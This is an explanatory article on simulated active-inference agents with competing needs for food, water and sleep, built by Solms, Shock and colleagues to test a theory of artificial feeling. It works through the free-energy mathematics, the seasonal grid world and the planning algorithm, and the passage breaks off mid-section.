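# Simulated agents with competing needs, built to test artificial feeling

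## The theory behind the agents and the published work

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, and Jonathan Shock, of the university's mathematics department, work on simulated agents with colleagues in South Africa, the United States and the Netherlands. Each agent has several needs, which are bodily variables it must keep within limits, such as the time since it last ate. If a variable passes its survival limit, the agent "dies" and the trial ends. The agents live in small computer worlds where conditions keep changing, so no fixed routine keeps them alive for long. The group wants to know whether a machine built this way could feel anything. The work is based on a theory of consciousness that Solms drew from research on the brainstem and then worked out mathematically with the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

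This work includes three systems that are easy to confuse. The foraging agent searches a grid for food, water and sleep, and its designers have published how long it survives. The 2026 agent is a more elaborate successor, and the published work on it so far is mainly a description. Hydar is a simulated microscopic animal with two needs, from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

### Homeostasis and allostasis

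Homeostasis keeps a bodily variable within the range in which the organism can live. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) give the example of human core temperature, which has a settling point between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. When the temperature seems to drift, the body can act to bring it back, for example by sweating, or the brain can reconsider whether the measurement was right.

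Allostasis is regulation that acts before a shortage occurs, as when an animal drinks before crossing dry ground. The simulated agents need this as much as ordinary regulation, which responds to an existing shortage, because an agent that waits until its thirst is nearly fatal may be too many steps from water to reach it in time.

Both depend on prediction. Sweating is a good response to heat only because it usually cools the body. Natural selection has in effect stored that prediction in the reflex, and problems start when such stored predictions fail.

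### Active inference

Friston's framework, active inference, treats perception, learning and action all as ways of keeping a quantity called free energy low.

An agent has to infer the hidden states of the world from its observations. It does this with a generative model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and the probability of each state following the last one, given what the agent did. In *Sophisticated Learning*, the revised paper on the foraging agent, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2025) write these probabilities as tables of numbers that the agent can revise with experience. "Belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution.

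Suppose a box may or may not contain food, with even odds. If there is food, the agent smells something 80% of the time; if there is none, it still smells something 20% of the time. The agent smells something. By Bayes's rule it should now put the chance of food at 80%. Free energy measures how far it is from having done so, plus how surprising the smell was under the model:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

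Here $q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about the hidden state $s$, $p(s\mid o)$ is the correct belief given the observation $o$, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The second term is the surprise. In the example the smell had a probability of one half, so the surprise is 0.69. If the agent keeps its even odds, the gap adds another 0.22 and free energy is about 0.92. Perception is the updating of this belief to 80%, which closes the gap and lowers free energy to 0.69. Free energy can then fall further only through learning, which gives the agent a better model, one that would have expected the smell. Because the gap is never negative, free energy is never smaller than the surprise, so an agent can limit its surprise by reducing free energy, which is usually easier to compute.

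*How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) uses a version of this for continuous signals, in which free energy simplifies, under some assumptions, to prediction error weighted by precision. A prediction error is the difference between what the agent sensed and what its model led it to expect. Precision is the inverse of variance and measures confidence. For example, two thermometers might both read one degree above the prediction. The good one's readings have a variance of 0.25, so its precision is 4; the poor one's have a variance of 4, so its precision is 0.25. The one-degree error therefore counts sixteen times as much when it comes from the good thermometer. Precision thus determines how much an error changes the agent's beliefs and actions, and an error with zero precision has no effect.

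In active inference, the designer writes an agent's preferences as observations that it expects to make. Most other learning agents in computer science instead receive a reward, a number that the designer attaches to good outcomes. An animal "expects" a body temperature near 37 °C if its model gives that reading a high probability, and it acts to make the expectation come true. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of a reading's probability. If a preferred reading has a probability of 0.9 and a dangerous one has 0.01, their surprises are about 0.1 and 4.6, so an agent that avoids surprise will avoid the danger.

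To choose what to do next, the agent scores each possible course of action (a "policy") by its expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\,(\text{expected information gain}) - \mathbb{E}\,[\ln p(o\mid C)]$$

$C$ stands for the preferences, and lower scores are better. A policy gets a lower score if it is expected to teach the agent about the hidden states or to bring observations that the agent prefers. For example, a hungry agent might walk straight to where it last found food, or first check whether the food is likely to still be there, and both options get a score on the same scale.

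None of this is unique to agents that might feel. Hodson and colleagues point out that other kinds of learning agent also seek reward and reduce uncertainty, and that expected free energy is a family of formulas, not all of them equivalent. Solms and Friston deny that every system to which this mathematics applies has feelings, so the case for feeling has to come from something more specific.

### Solms's hypothesis

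Solms came to the question through anatomy. In *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview from the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), he says that damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can reliably put a person into a coma, whereas children born without a cortex still startle, giggle and howl at appropriate times. He concludes that the basic form of consciousness is affect, a state that registers how well the organism's needs are being met, and that perception and thought become conscious only with its help. He grants that a sceptic could attribute the children's reactions to reflex, so he also relies on evidence from electrical stimulation of the brainstem, brain imaging and psychiatric drugs.

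Solms and Friston then propose that drifting away from a settling point registers as negative affect, that returning towards it registers as positive affect, and that the affect stops at the settling point itself. Psychologists call this good or bad direction valence. Much of what the account covers so far could happen without anyone feeling it, and Solms and Friston call it only "proto-mental". Feeling, meaning affect that someone consciously experiences, enters their account with precision, the confidence a system gives to its signals. A system can lower its free energy by acting, by changing its beliefs, or by adjusting this confidence, and they identify the adjustment of confidence, for which they give an equation, with consciousness. In their words, "Inferred precision is felt uncertainty." Confidence that things will turn out as expected feels good as it rises and bad as it falls.

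The earlier paper ties affect mostly to the precision of signals from inside the body. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted somewhat. Solms and colleagues now describe affect as a system's fluctuating confidence that it is on course to survive, and their agent adjusts its confidence in its policies. In both accounts, feeling registers a change in confidence about meeting one's needs.

Solms and colleagues use the example of animals caught in a burning building to explain why an organism would benefit from feeling. Ordinarily, breathing keeps the gases in the blood in balance without any attention, but this depends on air with roughly the usual mix of oxygen and carbon dioxide, which the burning building lacks. The animals have no reflex for this situation. If they can only try things at random, a few will happen on the right action and the rest will die. An animal that feels suffocation getting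 worse or better as it moves can tell whether its latest attempt is working while there is still time to try another. On this view, feeling is useful in situations that neither evolution nor habit has prepared the animal for, and everything else can run automatically.

Feeling also serves to choose among needs. A lecturer whose bladder fills during a long talk tends to notice it when the talk ends and they can do something about it, but will notice sooner if the need becomes acute enough. What the lecturer feels therefore depends on how one need compares with the others and on what the surroundings allow.

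These claims are disputed, and Solms and Friston concede that an organism could conceivably register changing uncertainty by some means other than feeling. So a program built on this theory could perform every function the theory attributes to feeling, and it would still be unclear whether the program feels.

### What an agent would have to have

Timmer (2024), in *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, the Delft thesis, turned the theory into an explicit specification: an agent that adjusts precision, has needs that compete, can sense its body and its surroundings, and can act. Solms and colleagues add that the environment must keep changing in ways the agent cannot fully foresee. Put together, the requirements come to this:

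- **Several needs.** With one need there is better and worse but nothing to choose between. Solms's standard illustration is that eight out of ten of thirst and eight out of ten of sleepiness do not make sixteen out of twenty of "total need". If they did, an agent could sleep its way out of thirst, and it would die.
- **Interoception and exteroception**, which are the sensing of one's own body and of the world outside. An agent without the former cannot tell how its needs stand, and without the latter it cannot tell which of them it has a chance to meet.
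- **Uncertainty.** In a world that never departs from the model, fixed responses would be enough, and on Solms's account there would be nothing to feel.
- **Action.** What the agent does has to alter its own prospects.
- **A way to set priorities** that responds both to the other needs and to the opportunities at hand.

An obvious objection to the item about several needs is that the agent compares its policies by expected free energy, a single number, which seems to combine the needs after all. Solms and colleagues reply that any agent must finally rank its options on one scale, but that theirs computes the number from a model that keeps the needs separate and requires each one to be met. That seems a fair answer in engineering terms. An agent can die of thirst with its other needs fully satisfied, and a model with a separate survival limit for each need will reflect this, where a plain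 weighted sum might not. Their suggestion that the different qualities of feeling might come from distinct categories of need goes beyond this engineering point.

Nothing on the list requires language or much intelligence. Solms told PRISM that large language models lack almost all of these features and that the agent he has in mind would be less intelligent than a zebrafish.

### The record so far

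The foraging agent appeared in August 2023 in *Planning to Learn* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023), which presented a new planning algorithm. Its seven authors included Solms, Shock and Ryan Smith. Smith and Rowan Hodson are both at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, Oklahoma. A revision with ten authors, *Sophisticated Learning*, followed in August 2025. St John Grimbly of Cape Town joined Hodson as corresponding author, and Shock and Smith were joint senior authors. Hodson and colleagues present the work as a contribution to machine learning and the study of decision-making. They compare how long agents survive under different algorithms and draw no conclusions about feeling.

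Hydar came from Timmer's thesis at Delft in April 2024. Charel van Hoof, a co-author of the foraging paper, proposed the topic to Timmer and, according to the university's record, supervised the thesis with M. Wisse. Timmer calls the result a proof of concept that uses a simple model in a heavily simplified environment. Hydar is the only one of the three systems whose stated purpose was to test whether Solms's definition of affect can be implemented as a program.

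The case study by Solms and colleagues appeared in September 2026. Its ten authors include Hodson, Grimbly, van Hoof and Shock, as well as Bruce Bassett and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Smith is not one of them, but they credit his intellectual contribution in the acknowledgements and add that he bears no responsibility for the conclusions. They cite the foraging paper as an early version of their architecture, describe a minimal agent, and predict how it would behave in a test researchers use to look for feelings in animals. They say their actual system is more elaborate, but they give neither its full engineering detail nor any measurements from it.

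| System | Needs | What it knows of its own body | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging agent (Hodson and colleagues) | Food, water, sleep | The exact level of each need | Survival times from up to 2,000 series of trials |
| 2026 agent (Solms and colleagues) | Three competing needs | Only what a limited set of signals reveals | A prediction, with no data in the case study |
| Hydar (Timmer) | Food, temperature | Readings from a sensor for each need | Two simulation experiments |

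The gap in the table's middle row may be closing. A month before the case study, Grimbly, Nicolas Kuske and eight colleagues, including Solms and Shock, released *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026). Its title indicates that it addresses the setting of priorities, the item on the list that the earlier foraging paper treated most simply. The case study does not cite it, so the two may not describe the same program. In October, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), which cites the August paper, distinguished two ways for an agent to put one need ahead of another. The agent can give more precision to the signals, or it can change the weight of its preferences.

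The Oppenheimer Memorial Trust, a South African charity, funded Grimbly's work on the foraging agent and, with the company Conscium, paid for the research in the case study. Conscium, which sells software for testing AI agents, also paid for travel and extra computing for the foraging paper. The Dutch Research Council and the Laureate Institute funded individual authors. Solms advises both Conscium and PRISM, so his public appearances with them are useful for learning what the team intends but are unlikely to include hard questions about it.

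One of those appearances was to be an online debate on 3 November 2026 with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. In the announcement, Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, Humphrey agrees with Solms in putting feeling above thinking, but he places conscious experience in the cortex and limits it to social animals that need a developed sense of self. An agent simpler than a zebrafish would fall far short of those criteria.

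The PRISM interview, from September 2025, gives the fullest account of the team's plans. The agents were then entirely virtual, and Solms intended to move the architecture into a robot once the computational details were settled. The team was also building a virtual-reality version of the agent's world for human volunteers, who can say what they feel as they search it for resources. Solms and Shock were drawing up a list of tests for feeling that other researchers might accept in advance. Solms expected the agent to pass some of the central ones within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030, and said that if it had not, the team had probably taken a wrong turning.

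## How hunger, thirst and tiredness are represented

The foraging agent's body consists of three counters, which record how many time steps have passed since the agent last reached food, water and sleep. Each counter goes up by one at every step, whether or not the agent moves, and resets to zero when the agent reaches a square with the matching resource. The resources never run out, and the agent doesn't have to stay on the sleep square to be rested. Hodson and colleagues call the labels nominal. Hunger, thirst and tiredness differ only in where their resources lie and how long the agent can go without them.

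The agent can survive 22 steps without food, 20 without water and 25 without sleep. Hodson and colleagues chose these limits by rule of thumb. They wanted the agent to live long enough to learn where things are, and what it learns in one trial carries over to the next. They made the limits unequal because real bodies use up different resources at different rates. The limits also had to be fairly short, because the resources move with the seasons and an agent with enough time could wait on one square until the resource it needed came back.

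### What each outcome is worth

At every step the agent observes one of four things on its square: food, water, sleep or nothing. Their values come straight from the timers, written here as $n$:

$$v(\text{food}) = n_{\text{food}} \qquad v(\text{water}) = n_{\text{water}} \qquad v(\text{sleep}) = n_{\text{sleep}} \qquad v(\text{empty}) = -1$$

An agent values food at 19 if it last ate 19 steps ago, and at almost nothing if it has just eaten. The small penalty for empty squares makes a short route slightly better than a long one. Once any timer passes its limit, all four values become −500.

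In active inference a preference is a probability, so these values still need converting. The usual method is

$$p(o \mid C) = \frac{e^{\,c\,v(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\,c\,v(o')}}$$

where $c$ is the preference precision, a fixed setting that weights preferred outcomes against information. In the 2023 version Hodson and colleagues set it to 0.1. If the timers for food, water and sleep stand at 19, 18 and 10, this formula gives them preferred probabilities of about 41%, 37% and 17%, with a little under 6% for an empty square. If $c$ were 1, food would get 73% and water 27%, with almost nothing left for the other two.

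The conversion makes the death penalty harder to interpret, because only differences between the values affect the result. If all four outcomes are worth −500, each gets a probability of 25% and the penalty has no effect. The limits can therefore deter the agent only if the planner receives the −500 as a raw score or the penalty differs between outcomes. The published pseudocode penalises empty squares and the other resources but apparently not the overdue one, whereas the text describes a penalty on every outcome. The calculations below use the raw values, which are easier to follow and lead to the same choice between food and water.

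### Why the preferences depend on the plan

Designers of active inference agents usually fix the preferences in advance, or let them change only with time. The foraging agent's preferences also depend on what it does. Suppose its food timer is at 10 and it is considering a plan that reaches food at step 8. That food will be worth 18 if the plan doesn't reach any earlier. If the plan also reaches food at step 2, the first visit will be worth 12 and the second only 6.

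Hodson and colleagues describe a circular dependency in which the agent has to find the plan that best satisfies the preferences created by that same plan. This causes no problem in practice because the planner searches a tree of imagined actions and keeps separate timers for each branch. It updates these timers after each imagined move, before calculating how valuable the next observation would be.

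Both plans in the example collect 18 points from food. Each visit earns points for the steps since the previous one, so the total is always the starting value of the timer plus the number of steps until the last visit. Extra visits along the way add nothing. The points therefore give the agent almost no reason to eat early, and only the limits make a long delay dangerous. The agent could let its hunger build up and collect everything in one visit without losing points, provided the visit still fell within the plan.

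The timers also make the agent account for travel time. A resource five steps away is worth its current timer plus five, because the need will have grown by the time the agent arrives. In Hodson and colleagues' 2023 simulations, agents that knew the map tended to head for whichever resource they expected to need most on arrival.

### A choice between food and water

Suppose the agent last ate 17 steps ago and last drank 16 steps ago. It slept recently, so we can ignore tiredness, and it knows for certain where the food and water are. Food is two steps to its left and water is one step to its right. The table shows both timers when the agent reaches each square, before any reset.

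| Step | Food first: square | Food timer | Water timer | Water first: square | Food timer | Water timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 17 | 16 | Start | 17 | 16 |
| 1 | Empty | 18 | 17 | **Water** | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | **Food** | 19 | 18 | Empty | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | Empty | 1 | 19 | Empty | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | Empty | 2 | 20 | **Food** | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | **Water** | 3 | 21 | | | |

Stopping first at the food is worth 19 and stopping first at the water is worth 17, so an agent that compared only these values would go left to the food. It would then need three more steps to reach the water and would die, because its water timer would be at 21, past the limit of 20. If it drinks first, it survives, because its food timer is at 21 when it reaches the food, below the limit of 22.

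The text and the pseudocode differ on when the agent dies. In the text, a timer must exceed its limit, but the pseudocode applies the penalty as soon as the timer reaches it, so the agent that eats first dies at step 4, one square short of the water. The better order is the same under either rule.

Without the limits, the two plans would earn almost the same number of points, 37 over five steps for eating first and 36 over four for drinking first. The −500 therefore decides which plan is better, but the agent can take it into account only if it looks four or five steps ahead. In the main experiments, the agent looked nine steps ahead.

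The points indicate little about danger, as a change between the two versions of the paper shows. In the 2023 version, the limits for food and water were the other way round, 20 for food and 22 for water. With those limits, the agent that eats first reaches water at 21 and survives, while the agent that drinks first starves on the way to the food. The safe order is reversed, although each resource is worth the same number of points in both versions.

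### Whether the agent adds its needs together

Solms and colleagues claim that needs can't be reduced to a weighted sum, and they support this by comparing needs to body weight and height. Weights of 70 and 90 kilograms differ in amount, but weight and height are different kinds of quantity. The foraging agent's preference function is public, so the claim can be checked against it.

Part of the claim is true, because the agent has a separate timer and limit for each need, and its observations fall into separate categories. Eating does not change the water timer, so no amount of food makes the agent less thirsty.

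But the comparison with weight and height doesn't fit, because all three timers count steps, and the preference function gives a step without food the same value as a step without water. If an agent's food and water timers both stand at 19, the two resources have the same value, even though the agent is three steps from its food limit and only one from its water limit. The "eight out of ten" illustration fits even less well. Eight tenths of the water limit is 16 steps and eight tenths of the sleep limit is 20, so an agent that has reached eight tenths of both limits will value sleep more than water.

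The planner then adds these values up in a tree search, where the expected free energy of an action includes that of the actions expected to follow it. A plan that finds food at one step and water at another gets credit for both in one total. Seventeen points from water can make up for 17 points of food that the agent never collects, and the total doesn't show which need the points came from.

The limits therefore stop the agent from making up for thirst by sleeping. The −500 penalty is large enough to do this when death is certain, since even resetting all three timers from one step below their limits would gain the agent only 64 points. It may not deter the agent when death is uncertain, because the planner works with expected values. If the −500 enters as a raw score, a 1% risk of dying lowers the expected score by five points, as much as five steps of hunger. The agent can therefore accept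 a small risk of death when planning, even though reaching a limit always ends the trial.

Hodson and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in some exploratory runs where they lengthened the limits to 30 steps. All the agents began by guessing the season instead of visiting the one square that would reveal it. A wrong guess no longer seemed likely to kill them, and they tended to check the square only when further guessing looked more dangerous.

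The limits also have no effect on planning while they are far off. While the water timer is below about 11, none of the nine-step plans the agent can examine reaches the water limit. Until the timer gets that high, thirst is only a source of points that the agent can trade against points from hunger and tiredness.

Solms and colleagues defend the single score on the grounds that the model behind it keeps the needs distinct and ensures that each one is met. This is therefore only partly true of the foraging agent, which can fairly be described as tracking its needs separately but adding them together when it decides. Whether each need is met depends on the size of the penalty and on how far ahead the agent can see.

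This way of handling needs isn't unique to active inference either. Hodson and colleagues tested the foraging agent against reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and based those rewards on the same three timers. If separate timers and limits are enough to make needs categorically distinct, then the reinforcement learning agents have categorically distinct needs too. That weakens any argument from this feature alone that hunger and thirst would feel different to the agent.

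The 2026 agent may do better on this point. According to Solms and colleagues, it infers which need is most pressing and gives it priority, while handling the others with stereotyped routines whose confidence levels stay fixed. The foraging agent picks the action with the best total score, without first choosing between thirst and hunger. An observer can see afterwards which need the action served.

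### Needs the agent knows exactly

The foraging agent is given exact values for its hunger, thirst and tiredness, whereas animals have to estimate the state of their bodies from limited and noisy signals. In the 2023 version, Hodson and colleagues explain that the timers holding these values are not among the observations in the agent's generative model. That model covers where the agent is, which season it is, and what it should observe as a result. The timers are kept outside it, and the planner reads them directly. The agent is also given the rule for how they change at each step, so it has nothing to learn about its own body.

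The agent therefore always knows how thirsty it is, though it can be quite wrong about where the water is. It can mispredict its future thirst, but only by misjudging what it will find on the way. It reads its timers directly, without a bodily signal whose precision it could raise or lower. Solms and Friston's 2018 account ties affect mostly to the precision of such signals, so the foraging agent can't test that part of the theory. It does have uncertain prospects of survival, which matter more in the later account.

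Both versions of the paper mention uncertain needs as a possible next step. Solms and colleagues implement them in the 2026 agent, which can be mistaken about what it needs.

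## The seasonal grid world that makes the needs compete

The foraging agent lives on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay still, and a move that would take it over the edge leaves it on the same square. At any moment one square has food, one has water and one is a place to sleep. The other squares have nothing the agent needs, and it can sense only the square it is on.

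The grid world has four seasons, and the season determines which squares have food, water and sleep. The agent can observe the season only from a square in the middle of the grid, which Hodson and colleagues call the hill. From there it learns only the season, not where the resources are, although the researchers describe the hill as giving a view of the whole environment.

At each step, the season has a 5% chance of changing to the next one in a fixed cycle. A season therefore lasts 20 steps on average, which is also as long as the agent can go without water. A full trial of 100 steps contains about five changes.

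The Cape Town group had worked on this kind of problem before. Shock, Smith and Solms advised Hodson's (2022) master's thesis, *Active Inference in Multi-Objective Dynamic Environments*, which compared active inference with other Bayesian methods in a changing environment with several goals.

### What the agent knows and what it must learn

In the main experiments, the agent knows from the start how its moves work, that the hill reveals the season, and how likely each season is to change to the next. It doesn't know which season a trial begins in, so it gives each of the four a probability of 25%. In its first trial, it also has no information about where the resources are.

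The agent has 400 combinations of square and season to learn about, and only 12 of them contain a resource. If it never finds water, it lives for about 20 steps, so a first trial without water covers at most 5% of the combinations. The agent has up to 120 trials to learn the rest.

The agent also has to connect each resource it finds with a season. Suppose it finds food without knowing the season, then walks five steps to the hill and sees that it is winter. If all seasons were equally likely beforehand, there is about a 77% chance that it was already winter when the agent found the food. The agent can easily link the food to the wrong season, and this becomes more likely the longer it takes to reach the hill.

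Solms and colleagues say that their agent lives in an "ever-changing and therefore always uncertain environment", but the seasonal grid only partly fits that description. Although the agent can't tell when the season will change, it has a complete list of the seasons, their correct order and the correct odds. In the burning building, by contrast, the animals meet something that their innate predictions don't cover. The closest equivalent in the grid is an early trial, when the agent has no map. By the later trials, a successful agent is mostly applying what it knows.

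### A route through winter

A calculation for one season shows how much time the agent has. Hodson and colleagues number the squares from 1 to 100, and the agent starts on square 51, at the left edge. In winter, the water is on square 67, the food is on 78 and the sleep square is 59. The hill is on 55 in every season. The distances below assume that the squares are numbered row by row, but numbering them by column would give the same distances.

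The agent in the table knows the map and goes to the hill first. The last two columns give the chance that it is still winter when the agent arrives, based either on what it saw on the hill or on having found the previous resource in its winter place.

| Step | Square | What is there | Still winter, judged from the hill | Still winter, judged from the last resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | Start | – | – |
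| 4 | 55 | Hill | Certain | – |
| 7 | 67 | Water | 86% | – |
| 9 | 78 | Food | 77% | 90% |
| 12 | 59 | Sleep | 66% | 86% |
| 15 | 67 | Water again | 57% | 86% |

The agent has met all its needs by step 12, well before any of them becomes dangerous. It can then go round the three resources in eight steps, so no timer goes above eight during winter. An agent that knows both the season and the map can survive easily.

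What an agent sees on the hill soon goes out of date. The season has a 90% chance of being unchanged after two steps, but only about a 60% chance after ten. An agent with a good map doesn't have to rely on the hill for long, because each resource it finds in the expected place confirms the season again, unless another season puts the same resource there.

Finding a resource missing is just as useful. Suppose the agent saw on the hill that it was winter, then walked three steps to winter's water square and found it empty. If its map is right, winter must have ended. Two season changes within three steps are very unlikely, so there is about a 95% chance that the next season in the cycle has begun, and the agent can go straight to that season's resource squares. Hodson and colleagues saw agents with full knowledge of the environment do this in their 2023 simulations.

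Even those agents often died, surviving on average for 71 to 77 of a possible 100 steps, depending on the algorithm. Staying alive within a known season is easy, but a full trial has about five season changes, and after a change, a resource the agent has just walked a long way towards may no longer be there.

Without a map, the agent learns much less from finding the same square empty. The season may have changed, or the agent may have linked the water to the wrong season several trials ago. It can't tell which by looking at the square, and all three timers keep running while it tries to find out.

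### Exploring, checking the season or using the map

At each step the agent in effect chooses between exploring squares it doesn't know, going to the hill to check the season, and heading for where it believes a resource to be. All three use the same limited supply of steps.

The number of extra steps needed to visit the hill depends on where the agent is. From the starting square, the hill lies on a shortest path to each of the winter resources, so the agent can check the season at the start of a winter trial without taking extra steps. Once the agent is circling the resources, the shortest detour to the hill adds four steps and lengthens the circuit from eight to twelve, which is still within a water limit of 20.

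The value of visiting the hill depends on what the agent already knows. Without a map, learning that it is winter doesn't help the agent find water. Exploring might, but then the agent won't know which season its discovery belongs to. The hill becomes useful when the agent has a map to go with the season, or when it has just found a resource and needs to work out when that resource will be there again. Algorithms differ in whether they account for this second use, and Hodson and colleagues designed the environment partly to show that difference. They acknowledge choosing a task in which they expected their new algorithm to do well.

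### What happens when the limits or the layout change

The pressure on the agent depends heavily on the survival limits. Walking distances may explain why agents with 30-step limits began by guessing the season instead of visiting the hill. Two random squares on a 10-by-10 grid are about 6.6 steps apart on average, so an agent can make three walks of that length in 20 steps and four in 30, one for each season. With 30 steps, an agent that knows the map could try each season's water square in turn and would often find water before it died.

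Agents also ignored the hill when Hodson and colleagues left the world unchanged but raised the preference precision from 0.1 to 1, which makes information count for less. These agents knew where the resources were in each season but not how the seasons changed, and they went straight to the resource squares to see which season it was. So an agent may skip the hill because it was built to give information less weight, rather than because its world is easy.

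An agent would need much longer limits still to wait on one square for its season to return, because three other seasons have to pass first, which takes 60 steps on average. Under the actual water limit, an agent waiting on a water square that has just gone dry has about a 7% chance of seeing the water return in time. Even with a 30-step limit, the chance would be less than 20%, so waiting is sensible only if the limits are far longer than any Hodson and colleagues report using.

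Hodson and colleagues also ran the two active inference algorithms on 15 random layouts, each with a new starting square and new resource squares for every season, to check that their results didn't depend on one map. They had first tried placing resources anywhere on the grid, but some were too far away for the agents to find and use reliably. If three squares are 6.6 steps apart on average, a round trip through all of them takes about 20 steps, which is the entire water limit. They therefore kept the resources within three squares of the hill in every direction, including diagonally.

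These layouts are even harder than the winter route above. Fifteen layouts with four seasons each make 60 arrangements of food, water and sleep, and the published coordinates give an average round trip of about 14 steps, ranging from 6 to 22. In four of the 60, the trip takes 22 steps, so an agent that just kept walking the circuit would die of thirst even with a perfect map. By the fortieth trial, agents with the better algorithm survived for about 26 steps on average, compared with about 41 on the main layout. Since an agent that finds no water lives for about 20 steps, many of them can't have survived long after their first drink.

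### Where the competition between needs comes from

Much of this world's difficulty would remain if the agent had only one need. If food, water and sleep always shared a square, the seasons would still move that square, and the agent would still have to learn where it was in each season. But it would never have to choose between eating and drinking. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) studied a world of roughly this kind in *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*. Their agent must find its way from home to food every day, past barriers, with very limited and uncertain information about its own location. The food and barriers may move from one day to the next, which makes the map hard to learn, but the agent has only one thing to look for.

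The needs compete in the seasonal grid when time is short, because the resources are on different squares and the agent can only be in one place at a time. In a permanent winter with a known map, the agent could visit the three resources in any order, because each round takes only eight steps. The order matters only when a timer is near its limit, usually because the agent has been searching. The seasons and the unknown map therefore make the needs compete indirectly, by using up steps that would otherwise have been enough for all three. The distances alone are long enough to make the needs compete in only a few arrangements, such as those with a 22-step round trip.

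*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026) uses a world where needs conflict more directly. AffectWorld is a 6-by-6 grid with two food squares and two water squares that never move. The agent has to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation, and it runs short of air while it stands on water. Relieving thirst therefore worsens suffocation, however well the agent knows the map. The conflict is fairly mild, because running out of air doesn't kill the agent and only makes staying on the water less attractive.

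Distance also mattered a great deal there. Grimbly and colleagues graded the layouts by how far the agent starts from the farther resource. In the hardest ones this is six steps, and every agent died because a full stomach lasts only five. In the easiest layouts hunger was the dominant need, so the agent had little reason to rank its needs. An agent that always gave its sharpest sensing to hunger survived 83% of the time, as did one that switched to whichever need was most pressing. Switching raised survival by 23.5 percentage points when the experimenters alternated whether food or water was more urgent. It also helped agents whose models were slow to change with experience. These agents survived about 90% of trials if they switched and about 65% if they always sharpened the same signal.

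One set of runs in the same experiments made the map unreliable by letting a food square turn to poison just as the agent stepped onto it. When the chance of this was 2%, the survival rate was 34 percentage points higher for agents that gave their sharpest sensing to the most pressing need than for agents that spread it evenly. At 10%, the advantage was only four points. Some of that decline reflects how few agents of either kind survived, but the results don't support the idea that putting the right need first is more valuable in a less predictable world.

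## How the agent plans and learns, and how long it survives

The foraging agent compares courses of action by their expected free energy and prefers the lowest score. In the seasonal grid it can be ignorant of two things, which season it is and where the resources are in each season. Hodson and colleagues therefore use a formula with a separate term for each:

$$G(\pi)= -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information about hidden states}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta)]\big]}_{\text{information about the model}}$$

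$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the observations that the policy $\pi$ might bring. The first term uses the preferences $C$, which come from the three timers. The second measures how far an observation would shift the agent's belief about the hidden state $s$, which here is the agent's square and the season. The third measures the same for its belief about $\theta$, the table of numbers it uses as a map.

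*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) explains the two kinds of information with a cup of tea. Not knowing whether there is milk in the tea is uncertainty about a hidden state, while not knowing what milky tea tastes like is uncertainty about the model. In one simulation, a rat chooses between a maze arm with a small, certain reward and an arm with a large, uncertain one. With the third term, the rat began by trying the uncertain arm, and mostly stayed with it if it gave a reward 75% of the time. Without the term, and with little randomness in its choices, the rat never discovered that the uncertain arm was better.

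On the grid, the agent can see the season only from the hill. If it gives each season a 25% chance, it gains ln 4, or about 1.39, units of information by looking. If it looked two steps ago and saw winter, another look should add only 0.33 units, because the season has probably not changed. After ten steps, another look should add 0.91.

The value of the third term depends on experience. For each combination of square and season, the agent counts how often it has observed food, water, sleep and nothing, and estimates the probabilities from these counts. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) uses an approximation under which one more look at a square with four possible outcomes is worth $3/(2N)$, where $N$ is the sum of the four counts. If every count starts at one, the first look is worth 0.375, and after ten looks the next is worth about 0.11. Each look at a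 square therefore makes the next one less valuable, whatever the agent finds there. In a maze of 64 squares, a simulated rat with only this motive visited nearly all of them in 64 moves. Without the term, it went back to its starting square after one move and stayed there.

### Preference precision and visits to the hill

Preferences and information can be added together because both are natural logarithms, and the preference precision $c$ sets how much preferences count relative to information. Under the usual conversion, finding food instead of an empty square improves the score by $c$ times the difference between their values. With $c$ at 0.1, checking the season is worth nearly 14 points to an agent that has no idea which season it is, as much as food would be if the agent had last eaten 13 steps ago. With $c$ at 1, checking the season is worth 1.4 points, less than food is worth to an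 agent that ate one step ago.

This explains why agents with the higher setting ignored the hill and guessed the season. One of the planners behaved much the same at any setting when Hodson and colleagues removed the term for information about hidden states. They chose 0.1 after preliminary runs because it produced moderate exploration, and they expect the best value to differ between tasks.

The designers therefore partly determine how curious the agent appears. The setting also stays the same however well or badly the agent is doing, unlike precision in Solms's theory, which a system has to infer.

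### Searching a tree of imagined moves

Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "go to the hill, then turn left". This makes poor use of the hill, because the reason for checking the season is to decide afterwards where to go. Sophisticated inference, the method that Friston and colleagues developed, lets later moves depend on what the agent finds. For each possible move, the planner does the following:

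1. It predicts which states the move could lead to and what the agent might observe there.
2. For each likely observation, it updates the agent's belief as if the observation had really happened.
3. From that new belief it scores every possible next move in the same way, and it repeats this until it reaches its limit, which is nine steps in the main experiments.
4. It passes the scores back up the tree, so that the score of the first move includes those of the moves likely to follow.

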